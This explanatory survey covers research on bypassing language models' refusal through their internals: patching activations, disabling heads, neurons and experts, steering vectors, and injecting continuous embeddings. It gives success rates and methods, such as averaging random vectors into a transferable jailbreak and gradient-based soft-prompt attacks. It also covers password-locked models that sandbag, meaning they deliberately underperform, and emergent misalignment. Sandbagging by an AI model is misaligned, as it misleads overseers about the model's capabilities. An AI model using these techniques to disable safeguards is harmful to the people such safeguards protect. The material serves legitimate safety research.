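Jenny and colleagues turned the test into an attack on Llama 4 Scout. For each of 520 harmful requests, they wrote a harmless version that changed as few words as possible. At the last token of the harmful request, they went through the layers in order and replaced only the coordinates where the two runs differed substantially. The model still refused if they replaced too few coordinates, and it answered the harmless version if they replaced too many.

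The attack produced usable answers to 32.8% of the requests, compared with 7.1% for the unmodified model, but it had 32 attempts per request, each with different settings, while the baseline was a single reply. A person made the final judgement because an automated judge had too often accepted vague replies, so the standard was stricter than in most studies. The result also depended on which twin was used. For requests about cyberattacks, trying up to three twins raised the success rate from 39.8% to 69.1%.

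An attacker who patches this way needs a suitable counterpart prompt for every request. Disabling a component can remove that need if the same component contributes to many refusals.

### Attention heads

Early results suggested that safety might depend on very few heads. In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024), disabling the highest-scoring head in Llama-2 7B raised the average attack success rate from 4% to 64%.

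Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, scored each head by how much of its output lay along the refusal direction. When they disabled 50 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3 8B, the model began to give detailed harmful answers. Disabling about 200 made the models' replies very short or incoherent. With 200 heads disabled, Qwen 7B answered 46% of requests by saying it was sorry but wasn't sure what the user meant, up from none with 50 disabled. A search for refusal phrases could count these replies as restored safety, although they more likely show confusion.

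In *Attention Is Where You Attack*, Srivastava and Panda (2026) got a very different result when they disabled up to 20 heads in each of three models. In each model, at most one refusal turned into an answer, out of 39 for Mistral 7B, 49 for Llama-3 8B and 50 for Gemma 2 9B. They then left the heads intact and added five optimised tokens to the prompt to draw attention away from the system prompt. Attention weights sum to one, so any attention these tokens receive leaves less for the safety instructions. This attack succeeded on 36% of 200 requests with Mistral, 30% with Llama-3 and 1% with Gemma.

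Srivastava and Panda conclude that later computation compensates for a missing head but can't detect a misdirected one. Compensation is plausible, but they didn't measure whether other components took over. They also chose heads by the strength of their attention to the system prompt, whereas Huang and colleagues chose heads by their output to the residual stream. A head can attend to the safety instructions without contributing much to the refusal. The success of the added tokens also doesn't show that the selected heads were responsible, since those tokens can affect every head in the model.

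### Neurons

A *neuron* is one number in the intermediate vector of an MLP. If neuron i has the value hᵢ, it adds hᵢwᵢ to the residual stream, where wᵢ is a vector fixed by the weights. In *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), researchers had to copy the values of about 20,000 neurons, or 3% to 6% of the total, from a safety-trained model into a less safe version to restore over 90% of the safety improvement.

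Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026), in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, removed most refusals by changing one neuron in each of seven Qwen3 and Llama-3.1 models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. The average success rate on 100 held-out requests was 91.7%, compared with 93.1% for ablating the refusal direction at every layer. The judge counted a reply as a success only if it was coherent and did not refuse. A second judge, which checked for unsafe content, gave almost the same average.

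This doesn't mean that one neuron normally produces the refusal. Kazemi and colleagues fixed the neuron at a constant value m, which changes the stream by

(m − hᵢ)wᵢ

If m is extreme, this amounts to adding a large steering vector. In all seven models, the most effective value had the opposite sign to the neuron's usual response to harmful requests and was about 3 to 35 times as large. The experimenters also tried zero, which switches the neuron off, but it was never the most effective value. In Qwen3 14B, three neurons each sufficed on their own. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker can control refusal through one neuron, but it is weaker evidence that the model relies on that neuron.

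The extreme values also lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by 8.8 points on average. Scaling the change to the neuron's response to each prompt reduced that loss to 0.6 points and still gave a success rate of 90.4%.

### Experts

In a *mixture-of-experts* model, each layer has several smaller networks, called experts, in place of one MLP, and a router selects a few of them for each token. If particular experts handled refusal, an attacker could disable them or steer tokens to other experts. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) reports that most attacks that force or suppress experts have succeeded on 20% to 40% of requests.

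*GateBreaker* (Wu, Behrouzi et al., 2025) did better by disabling selected neurons inside the experts. Setting fewer than 3% of the neurons in each targeted layer to zero raised average attack success from 7.4% to 64.9% across eight models, and from 1.6% to 80.2% in OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. Disabling the same neurons in an Italian version of GPT-OSS 20B raised success from 0% to 82.4%, so fine-tuning by someone else doesn't necessarily move the vulnerable components.

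Wu and colleagues found no expert reserved for harmful requests. The experts that such requests used most also processed harmless ones, and removing too many of them made the models produce nonsense. Marbut and colleagues tested for a safety expert by computing a refusal direction from one expert's output and subtracting it from the stream. On average, this had 78% of the effect of subtracting a direction computed from the whole layer, but only 54% when they had to use the layer and token position that worked best for the whole-layer direction. Experts that the router chose more often for harmful requests gave better directions than randomly chosen experts in only one of the three models.

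*RASET* (2026) nevertheless finds routing differences useful for choosing which experts to retrain. It warns that methods based on refusal alone may select experts whose removal changes the wording of refusals or degrades the text in general. The two findings are compatible because an expert can be a good target for retraining even if its output is not a good steering direction.

### How concentrated refusal is

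Changing a small share of a model's components often disables refusal, but those components are spread across the network, so refusal doesn't seem to have a single location. When Wu and colleagues disabled neurons only in the first half of each model's layers, average attack success was 40.8%, compared with 64.9% when they disabled neurons across all layers.

How concentrated refusal is also depends on training. Nguyen and colleagues trained the same base models in three ways. In Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning left one late attention head with the strongest effect, and this head worked against refusal. Training on written safety reasoning made one late MLP dominant, while preference training, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers, spread the effect over several MLPs. In Gemma 2 9B, all the components tested had similar effects after either ordinary fine-tuning or preference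 training. Huang and colleagues randomly disabled half of the heads during safety training to spread refusal out. When they then disabled heads in the finished model, harmful answers increased much more slowly.

How vulnerable a model looks depends on whether a study counts missing refusals or harmful answers. In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026), disabling 0.1% of MLP activations reduced refusals by an average of 54 percentage points in four Llama models and 67 points in four Qwen models. But scores on StrongREJECT, which also rates the content of replies, rose by an average of only 6% for Llama and 31% for Qwen. The models evidently stopped refusing many requests without giving useful harmful answers to them.

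Several of the other studies use better measures of success than the absence of refusal phrases. Kazemi and colleagues and Wu and colleagues check for unsafe content and try to exclude gibberish, and Marbut and colleagues count evasive replies separately. These checks don't show that the instructions in a reply would work. Jenny and colleagues come closest by having a person assess whether answers are usable. Their success rate is much lower than the highest rates reported for neurons and experts, although the models and requests also differ.

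### Copying one coordinate to unlock a hidden ability

Patching can also reveal abilities that a model has been trained to hide. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) studied password-locked models, which had been fine-tuned to answer multiple-choice questions correctly when the prompt contained a password and incorrectly otherwise. The "reference" is the same model running with the password, so the method doesn't transfer knowledge from a stronger model.

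Le and colleagues copy only one coordinate of the activation at each of a few layers. They compute a difference-in-means direction v from the last token's activations with and without the password. They then apply the corrected ablation formula of Marshall and colleagues, with the target t set to the average coordinate along v when the password is present:

h′ = h − (v·h)v + tv

Since t is the same for every question, the edit can't supply the answers.

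In one model, the coordinate averaged −28 when the model was locked and 68 when it was unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the edit had moved the coordinate about 61% of the way, to roughly 31. Ordinary ablation would set the coordinate to 0, only 29% of the way. The table shows the percentage of the accuracy gap between the locked and unlocked model that each method recovered. A negative value would mean accuracy fell below the locked level.

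| Model | Setting the coordinate to zero | Reference-grafting | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 34 | 98 | 102 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 6 | 94 | 100 |
| Llama-3 8B | 68 | 96 | 92 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 101 | 100 | 100 |

Two to five pairs of examples were enough to find a direction that worked. A direction computed from school science questions also unlocked answers about hazardous biology, so it seems to represent withholding in general rather than a particular subject. But directions computed from models prompted to answer incorrectly recovered almost nothing in models locked by fine-tuning.

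The method failed when Le and colleagues added circuit breakers, which divert a model's activations, to the password lock. The graft that had recovered 99% of the gap on the plain lock recovered −11%. The model still had the ability, since it answered well with the password, and removing the circuit-breaker weights restored the plain lock. Le and colleagues argue that these weights divert the activations again on every run, so later layers undo a fixed edit made earlier. As evidence, they fitted a more flexible edit that almost exactly reproduced the unlocked coordinate but recovered no more than 2% of the gap.

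Results were less clear-cut on a circuit-broken model that other researchers had released. Grafting seemed to recover 89% of the gap when Le and colleagues looked only at the scores for the answer letters. The figure fell to 35% when they let the model write freely and required coherent text. The circuit breakers had disrupted the model's ability to write out an answer but left much of its ability to choose one accessible.

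## Steering vectors that weaken safety by design or by accident

Ablating the refusal direction or grafting a coordinate targets a behaviour that someone has already located inside the model. Developers also edit activations for everyday purposes, such as changing a model's tone or making it answer in a fixed format, usually by adding a steering vector while the model runs. Several research groups have found that such vectors can weaken refusal even when their purpose is unrelated to safety.

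### Building a vector and choosing its strength

Steering adds αv to the activation at a chosen layer, where v is the steering vector and the coefficient α sets its strength. The most common way to obtain v is to contrast examples that show a trait with examples that don't. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) do this with multiple-choice questions for traits such as sycophancy or openness in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. Each question appears twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows the trait and once by the letter of the opposite answer. They again use the difference-in-means method, subtracting the second letter's activation from the first's and averaging the results over all questions.

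A *sparse autoencoder*, the kind of network that Joad and colleagues used to break refusals down into features, supplies vectors without any such contrast. It learns to rebuild one layer's activations from a list of features. The list is much longer than the activation itself, but only a few features may be active at a time. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, write it as

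z = TopK(Wₑᵀx), x̂ = W_d z

The matrix Wₑ gives each feature a score for the activation x. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and W_d turns the result into x̂, an approximation of x. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature. If two features are active, with values 5 and 2 and directions p and q, x̂ is 5p + 2q. Because so few features are active at once, many features respond to something a person can name, such as Portuguese text. Adding more of that feature's direction to x pushes the model towards writing Portuguese.

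A vector can also come from comparing two models. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, ran a model and a fine-tuned copy of it on the same prompts and averaged the differences between their activations. With any method, the data may come from a third party. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) considers an attacker who alters the contrast examples so that the vector also suppresses refusal.

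The effect of a steering vector depends on its strength as well as its direction. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours. As they increased the strength, the target trait became more pronounced up to a low or moderate level and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Averaged over all trials, coherence was 49 out of 100 with steering, compared with about 88 when they asked for the behaviour in the prompt instead.

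The same pattern appears when the target is harmful compliance. Cao and colleagues steered Qwen3.5 27B at five strengths and counted replies that were both harmful and coherent. The share was 0.3% at α = 1, 37.4% at 2.5, 12.8% at 3 and zero at 5. At 5, only 4 of 313 replies were coherent, so steering had broken the model rather than made it safe. The right strength may also depend on how the model is used, since *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports that a strength calibrated in single-turn chat doesn't carry over to a model working as an agent.

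### Random directions and harmless features

Korznikov and colleagues measured how much steering in random directions weakens a model's safety. They tested instruction-tuned Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Falcon 3 and Falcon-H1 models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. Without steering, none of the models complied with any of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. Adding random vectors raised compliance to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the prompt.

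The judge was another language model, Qwen3 8B, which was told to label incoherent or repetitive replies as safe. People checked 100 replies that it had labelled unsafe and agreed with 94 of the labels. Gibberish therefore can't account for the result. The check didn't cover harmful replies that the judge missed, so the true rates could be higher.

The experimenters set the length of each added vector as a multiple of the average activation length at that layer. In the main test on Llama 3.1 8B, the multiple was 0.75. Even at this strength, the model's score on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, fell by less than 1%. Across all pairs of vector and request, Llama complied 4.6% of the time and Qwen2.5 7B complied 3.8% of the time. Llama complied most often with requests involving fraud or deception, at 13%, and almost never with those involving sexual content or economic harm.

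Korznikov and colleagues next tested 1,000 sparse autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B, and the overall rate was again 4.6%. On a single request, the features raised the rate by 1 to 4 percentage points more than random vectors at the same layer and strength. The most effective features had labels such as "brand identity" and "modal auxiliary verbs expressing possibility", which a reviewer would have no reason to flag as dangerous. With the "brand identity" feature at its default settings, a public steering service produced a scam email, preceded by a statement that it would not actually write one.

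Steering with 817 of the 1,000 features made the model comply with at least one of the 100 requests. This mostly follows from the average success rate of 4.6%, since a feature with that rate would succeed on four or five requests out of 100. The most successful feature worked on 35. A feature's success on one kind of request predicted little about its success on another, which makes it hard to screen features in advance with a few test prompts.

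An attacker can combine random vectors that each break one request into a vector that also works on other requests. Korznikov and colleagues averaged 20 random vectors that had each made the model comply with the same request, rescaled the average to length one, and tested it on the other 99 requests. On average, compliance was about four times as high as with random vectors. It rose from 5.7% to 63.4% on Falcon 3 7B and reached 50.4% on Llama 3.1 70B, roughly double the random rate, but it fell on Qwen2.5 32B. The attacker needs to be able to add vectors to the model's activations and read its replies, but doesn't need its weights or gradients.

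Averaging probably works because the successful vectors share a small useful component. Suppose each vector is random except for a component of 0.03 along a direction that weakens refusal. The average keeps the 0.03, but the random parts largely cancel, leaving a length of about 0.22. Rescaling to length one then raises the useful component to about 0.13, more than four times the original.

### Steering for helpfulness or for JSON

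In that experiment the attacker did the steering. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) instead studied a developer who steers a model to make it more useful and an attacker who can only send it text. They built one vector, meant to reduce needless refusals, from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with the opening of a refusal and the opening of a helpful answer. They built a second, meant to make the model answer in JSON, a standard data format, from the difference between prompts with and without a request for JSON.

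The compliance and JSON vectors both had their intended effects on Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Gemma 7B. On Gemma, for example, the compliance vector cut refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON from 69% to 81%. But on the 400 harmful requests of HarmBench, sent without any jailbreak, the compliance vector raised Llama-3's attack success rate from 2% to 38.5%, and the JSON vector raised Llama-2's from 0% to 11.5%.

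The first result is less surprising than the second. A vector that contrasts refusing with complying is close to a reversed refusal direction by construction, even when the examples are about harmless topics. The JSON vector has no such connection to refusal, so it is better evidence that ordinary steering can have side effects on safety.

Steering also made jailbreaks succeed more often. A method that automatically combines persuasive tactics succeeded on 77% of requests against the unsteered Llama-2, 89% with JSON steering and 95% with compliance steering. Two other automated attacks improved too, but Xiong and colleagues tried those on only 50 requests, so the smallest gain, from 10% to 14% with JSON steering, was two additional successes.

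Li and colleagues studied a wider range of traits in Llama-2 7B, Gemma 7B and four Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. They used JailbreakBench and two simple jailbreak templates, one that forbids apologies and disclaimers and one that makes the model begin its reply with a given sentence. GPT-4o mini sorted the replies into safe, jailbroken and incomprehensible. Depending on the trait, steering raised attack success by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. For harmful requests without a template, the change was usually below 15 points.

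A trait's meaning was a poor predictor of its effect on attack success. Steering towards sycophancy generally made attacks easier, as one might expect, but steering towards coordination with other AI systems made them harder. Steering against LGBTQ rights also lowered attack success, and it made the Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests.

### Two explanations

Xiong and colleagues attribute the damage to the first few words of the reply. A safety-trained model usually begins a refusal with something like "I'm sorry", and the opening of a reply strongly influences the rest. If steering makes that refusal opening less likely, the model may start answering and carry on. To test this, they gave the original and steered models the same harmful answers, written by a third model, and measured how far the two models' next-token probabilities diverged at each position. The gap was largest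 at the first few tokens and shrank quickly.

This fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it. From the second sentence on, both models are given an answer that is already harmful, which even the unsteered model would probably continue. The gap would then shrink whether or not steering still had an effect later in the answer. JSON steering is also supposed to change the first token, since a JSON object opens with a brace.

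Li and colleagues instead compared the cosine between each steering vector and the refusal direction r with the vector's effect on attack success under the second template. Adding a vector that points partly against r lowers the activation's component along r, much as subtracting the refusal vector would. In five of the six models, the correlation was between −0.92 and −0.95, so the cosine accounted for at least 85% of the variation. Qwen2.5 3B showed no relationship. The reported statistics imply only about nine vectors per model, but the same strong pattern in five models is unlikely to be due to chance.

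A correlation doesn't show that the overlap causes the damage, so they used directional ablation to remove the overlap from each steering vector before adding the vector. Most of steering's effect on attack success remained, so the overlap explains only part of it. For Qwen2.5 14B under the same template, the average absolute change in attack success fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points. Averaged across the attacks, the correction removed 15% to 25% of the effect in five models and 11% in Qwen2.5 3B.

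The cosine is therefore a much better predictor of the damage than an explanation for it. Li and colleagues suggest that a vector opposed to r may also oppose other refusal directions in the model, or that later layers may restore the missing component. Both explanations are plausible given Wollschläger and colleagues' findings on refusal cones, and both imply that correcting for one known direction isn't enough. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) also finds that this simple correction helps little. It proposes searching directly for the harmful part of the vector, while preserving the intended effect and limiting refusals of harmless requests.

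Other evidence on the overlap is mixed. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) splits a composite steering vector into parts and reports that removing those related to rejection increases compliance with harmful requests, as the overlap account predicts. However, Korznikov and colleagues found an average cosine of only 0.027 between the 30 most harmful autoencoder features and the refusal direction. Llama 3.1 8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and random vectors in a space of that size typically have cosines of about 0.016, positive or negative. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the features interfere with refusal in some more complicated way. That may be right, but the success of their averaged vector suggests that components too small to notice in one vector can still matter.

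The two explanations are compatible. One concerns the activations that lead to a refusal and the other concerns the first words of the refusal, and a shift in the activations could easily change those words. Xiong and colleagues make a similar connection. If the model refuses when some score w·h is high enough, steering changes that score by α(w·v), which can take a harmful request below the threshold. They report that about 60% of steered harmful prompts crossed to the "harmless" side of a boundary, but they drew that boundary in a two-dimensional t-SNE plot, which distorts distances, so the percentage is only a rough indication.

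### Vectors taken from badly trained models

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated areas, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Cao and colleagues tested whether a steering vector can reproduce this effect without changing any weights. They fine-tuned six models on 6,000 examples of insecure code, computed the average difference in activations between each fine-tuned model and its original, and added three times that difference to the original's activations. The table shows the percentage of 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT that received an answer GPT-4o mini judged harmful and coherent.

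| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0 | 11.5 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.3 | 13.4 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0 | 19.8 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.4 |

Steering did more damage than fine-tuning in all six models, and the same was true on a second set of 300 requests. The fine-tuned models also tended to insert programming content that nobody had asked for, and the steered models' harmful answers contained less of it. Vectors from models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports had similar effects on Qwen3.5 27B.

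Cao and colleagues conclude that steering can be a more serious risk than fine-tuning, but the comparison depends on the steering strength. Tripling the vector pushes the model further than fine-tuning did, at least at the steered layers. In the separate test of strengths described above, the vector at its natural size produced harmful answers to only 0.3% of requests, even though that test steered 16 layers instead of four. The results do show that the vector can undo much of a model's refusal behaviour, even when the fine-tuned model it came from still refuses nearly everything, as Llama 3.1 8B did.

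As a control, they repeated the procedure with secure code. The resulting vector produced no harmful answers on either benchmark, and nearly all replies were coherent, so adding a fine-tuning difference is not enough by itself to cause harmful answers. However, the two vectors were not rescaled to the same length, so the secure one may simply have been weaker. The model fine-tuned on secure code, though, did give harmful answers to 9.9% of the StrongREJECT requests, half the rate of its insecure counterpart. Some of the harm in the fine-tuned models therefore seems to come from fine-tuning in general rather than from the insecure examples.

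Whether any of this counts as "emergent misalignment" is debatable. The research that introduced the term distinguished it from a jailbreak because the models it studied could still refuse direct harmful requests while giving disturbing answers to open-ended questions. Cao and colleagues measured answers to harmful requests, so a vector that only weakened refusal would score just as highly.

Their method does give some support to the explanation based on first words. They applied the vector only while the model read the prompt and produced the next three tokens, which was enough to get complete harmful answers. But the keys and values from the steered prompt stayed in the cache, so the steering could still influence the rest of the reply.

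### Whether models notice steering

If a model could tell that someone was altering its activations, it might report the tampering or refuse to continue. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Claude models that Anthropic had released by mid-2025 could detect such changes. He told the model that a "thought" might be injected into its activations, added a vector for a concept such as "betrayal" on some trials, and asked whether it detected anything. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

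Lindsey counted only cases where the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words. He also checked that the same vectors didn't make the model say yes to unrelated questions. But the prompt explained the experiment, which an attacker wouldn't do. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the injection.

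Later work disagrees about what such reports mean. According to *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), injections make Llama 3.1 8B more likely to answer yes to any question, even whether humans can breathe underwater, and this explains all of its apparent detection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) finds moderate detection rates with no false positives in other open-weight models and argues that a simple push towards "yes" can't explain them. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reports that large open models often detect that something is wrong without identifying what, and then guess a common word such as "apple". *Latent Introspection* (2026) finds that the model can detect an injection even when the vector is removed before the question, leaving traces only in the cached keys and values.

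Some critics consider a model's ability to detect changes in its internals mere anomaly detection, whereas *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) argues that it can qualify as introspection. The distinction hardly matters for security, because detecting a change is useful even if the model can't identify the cause. A low false-alarm rate matters more, since most users will never encounter a model whose activations have been tampered with.

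Training can make models much better at detecting steering. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven open models to report injected concepts and tested them on 121 concepts that were not in the training data. Qwen2.5 32B's detection rate rose from 7.9% to 95.5%, while Llama 3 8B reached only 43.3%. None of the seven raised a false alarm on clean inputs in this test.

The trained detectors worked only on vectors similar to those in training. When Rivera and Africa used other methods to build vectors for the same concepts, the vectors had quite different directions, and detection in Gemma 2 9B fell to between 1% and 9%. Detection was zero for random vectors, which is unsurprising because the model had been trained not to report random noise. Such a detector would therefore probably miss the random vectors that Korznikov and colleagues used. An attacker who knew the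 training method could also choose a vector unlike those used in training.

### Whether models resist it

Training the models to detect steering didn't help them resist it. Rivera and Africa steered five of them towards wrong answers to factual questions, and all five gave these answers more often after detection training than before. For Qwen2.5 32B, the rate rose from 21% to 35%. Part of the increase occurred because the untrained models became incoherent at high steering strengths, and incoherent replies didn't count as the intended wrong answer.

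Safety got worse in the same way. Under a vector that promotes compliance, the trained Qwen model's rate of compliance with harmful requests was 32 to 36 percentage points higher than the original's at every strength tested. Even without steering, its compliance had risen from 1% to 23%, so the training itself had damaged refusal. Rivera and Africa also suggest that the signal behind the verbal report doesn't feed back into the computation to cancel the injected vector.

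Models sometimes recover from steering without special training. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday topics while adding unrelated autoencoder features to their activations. When Llama 3.3 70B was asked about probability and steered towards body positions, it began to describe standing and sitting, then wrote that it had made a mistake and returned to the question. Llama restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of steered replies, and the four smaller models did so in less than 1%. None of the models restarted in 7,892 unsteered trials. Telling Llama to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself drifting raised its rate to 14.8%.

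Much of this self-correction probably comes from the model noticing errors in its text rather than detecting the vector. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered Llama an off-topic opening to continue, it corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model. However, the text already written doesn't fully explain how well the steered model did after a correction, so some internal resistance may be involved. An off-topic answer is also easier to detect than a fluent answer to a harmful request, which is on topic and gives the model no such reason to start again. If developers strengthened this resistance, it could also work against vectors they add for safety because, as McKenzie and colleagues point out, the model can't distinguish them from harmful ones.

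## Injecting vectors that no text could produce

The attacks described so far change activations inside the model. In *embedding injection*, the attacker instead gives the model input vectors that need not match the embedding of any token. Some systems accept vectors from users or from other software, so an attacker doesn't always need control of the machine that runs the model.

### Searching a continuous space

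A model with 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary has 50,000 embeddings, and someone writing a text prompt can only choose among them. Suppose a tiny model has three tokens with the embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Typing one token gives the model one of these three vectors, but someone who supplies the vector directly can also choose (0.9, 0.1) or (40, −7).

This freedom makes it much easier to search for an effective attack. There is nothing halfway between two tokens, so an attacker limited to text has to swap whole tokens and check the result. A vector can change by a tiny amount, and the gradient shows, for every coordinate at once, whether a small increase would make a chosen reply more or less likely. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, place the injected vectors e after the request and update them repeatedly:

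new e = e − α × sign(∇L)

The loss L is high when the model gives the target reply a low probability, ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to e, and α is the step size. The attack leaves the weights unchanged. The target is only an affirmative opening, such as "Sure, here is", so the attacker needs no example of a harmful answer. The attacker does need a copy of the model to compute the gradient.

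### Aligned and "unlearned" models

Schwinn and colleagues tested the attack on the 2023 models Llama-2 7B, Vicuna 7B, Mistral 7B and LlamaGuard 7B. They first optimised vectors separately for each harmful request. Success rates reached 100% on every model, except for 99.4% on Vicuna with a single injected vector. Getting an affirmative reply took nine updates on average.

These rates are generous because Schwinn and colleagues collected replies throughout the optimisation and counted an attack on a request as successful if any reply contained no refusal phrase. When they counted only the first reply that began with the target opening, the rate on Llama-2 fell to 68.5%. Replies under attack were at least as predictable to a language model as ordinary ones, which suggests that the attack didn't produce gibberish, although repetitive text is predictable too. They didn't check whether the answers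 were correct.

A single set of vectors can also work on many requests. The researchers optimised one set on 130 requests and tested it on the remaining three quarters of the collection. Fine-tuning Llama-2 for 50 updates gave a success rate of 88.8% on these requests. The injected vectors matched that rate after 30 updates and reached 93.6% after 90.

The same method can test whether a model has lost information or still stores it but doesn't output it. *Unlearning* is training that aims to remove particular knowledge, and other researchers had used it to make a version of Llama-2 7B forget Harry Potter. Of 55 questions about the books, the original model answered 19 correctly (34.5%) and the unlearned model answered 2 (3.6%). With injected vectors, the unlearned model gave the right answer at least once for 17 of the questions (30.9%).

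The first two figures are for single answers, while the third allows many attempts, so they don't show that nearly all the knowledge survived. When Schwinn and colleagues sampled 100 answers per question from the unlearned model without injecting anything, they found a correct answer for 27.8% of the questions. Repeated questioning could therefore have recovered most of what the attack did.

A second test is somewhat better evidence for the injection itself. It used TOFU, a collection of questions about invented facts, which a model can know only from being trained on them. After unlearning, the word overlap between the model's replies and the correct answers was 0.28 or 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the unlearning method. The attack raised it to at least 0.49, even though the target was always "Sure, the answer is", which contains no facts. A reply can share words with the correct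 answer and still be wrong, so word overlap is also an imperfect measure of recovered knowledge.

### How much text one vector can dictate

Schwinn and colleagues had to force only the opening of a reply, and the model supplied the rest. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much exact text an attacker can dictate. He chose a random sequence of tokens as the target, then changed the vectors at the first a positions of the prompt until the model's most likely continuation was exactly that sequence. The longest sequence he could force in half of his attempts followed a simple law:

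t_max = κfa/n

The *attack multiplier* κ is the number of output tokens an attacker can dictate by changing one whole vector. The attacker may change a fraction f of each vector's coordinates, and the same change has to work on n prompts, each with a different target. In Pythia 1.4B, a small open model, κ is about 128, so an attacker who controls one whole vector can dictate about 128 tokens, and one who controls a quarter of the coordinates in two vectors can dictate about 64. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens* (Fort, 2025), a later version of the study, gives an example where changing only the vector for the word "A" makes a model complete "A simple math problem: 1 + 2 =" with a 40-token poem.

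Fort explains the law by counting bits. A vector of d numbers with p bits each has dp bits, and picking one token from a vocabulary of V takes log₂V bits. If the attacker needs χ input bits to control one output bit, then

κ = dp/(χ log₂V)

A vector in Pythia 1.4B has 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, or 32,768 bits in total. Specifying one output token takes about 15.6 bits, so specifying 128 tokens takes about 2,000 bits. The ratio of vector bits to output bits, χ, is therefore about 16.

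| Model | Numbers per vector | Output tokens per vector (κ) | Input bits per output bit (χ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 512 | 24 | 22 |
| Pythia 410M | 1,024 | 70 | 15 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 16 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 2,560 | 105 | 25 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 43 | 49 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78 | 27 |

If χ were constant, κ would grow in proportion to the length of the vector. This roughly holds for the Pythia models, although the largest has a lower κ than the 1.4B model despite its longer vectors. Phi-1 and Phi-1.5 have vectors of the same length, but their values of κ differ by almost a factor of two, so training evidently matters too. The largest model tested had 2.8 billion parameters, so the law may not fit current models well.

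Attacks on tokens were far weaker than attacks with vectors. In Pythia 70M, Fort needed about eight input tokens to dictate one output token, whereas a single vector dictated 24, making a vector about 200 times as powerful as a token. A vector in this model has about 520 times as many bits as a token, so counting bits predicts the right order of magnitude. Tokens were more effective per bit, needing about 8 input bits to control each output bit, compared with 22 for vectors. Fort attributes this to training, since the model had learned to respond to tokens and had never received arbitrary vectors. He also searched for tokens one position at a time, and a better search might have narrowed the 200-fold gap.

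Dictating text to a model doesn't extract knowledge from it, because the attacker has to know the text already. Dictation would matter more if someone else relied on the output, for example if an injected vector made a coding assistant write a particular command. The injected vector doesn't have to be near the output. In Pythia 70M, putting 100 tokens of unrelated text between the two made no visible difference, and after 2,000 tokens one vector could still dictate about eight tokens.

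### Where systems accept vectors

Models that process images are the most familiar case. An image encoder turns a picture into vectors and places them among the text embeddings. An attacker who can only upload a picture is limited to vectors that some picture produces, so Fort's description of this as direct access to activations is somewhat too strong. But pixel values can change in much finer steps than words, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values. Schwinn and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks through images succeeded on models that were hard to attack through text. Audio encoders should allow similar attacks because they also convert a nearly continuous signal into vectors.

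Fort's other example is retrieval, in which a system looks up documents and adds them to the prompt. Some designs insert the documents as vectors rather than text, so whoever runs the retrieval software can write any vector into the model's input. Someone who can only plant a document in the database is limited to vectors that the encoder can produce.

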